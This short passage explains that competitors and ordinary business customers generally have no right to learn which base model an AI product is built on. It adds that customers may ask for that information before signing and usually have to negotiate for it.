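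A competitor has no right to be told which base model a product uses, although it can read whatever the seller has to publish and can often test the product. An ordinary business customer has little more right to know. It can ask for the base model's name before signing, but it will usually have to negotiate for it because neither the licence nor the law requires the seller to disclose it to the customer.
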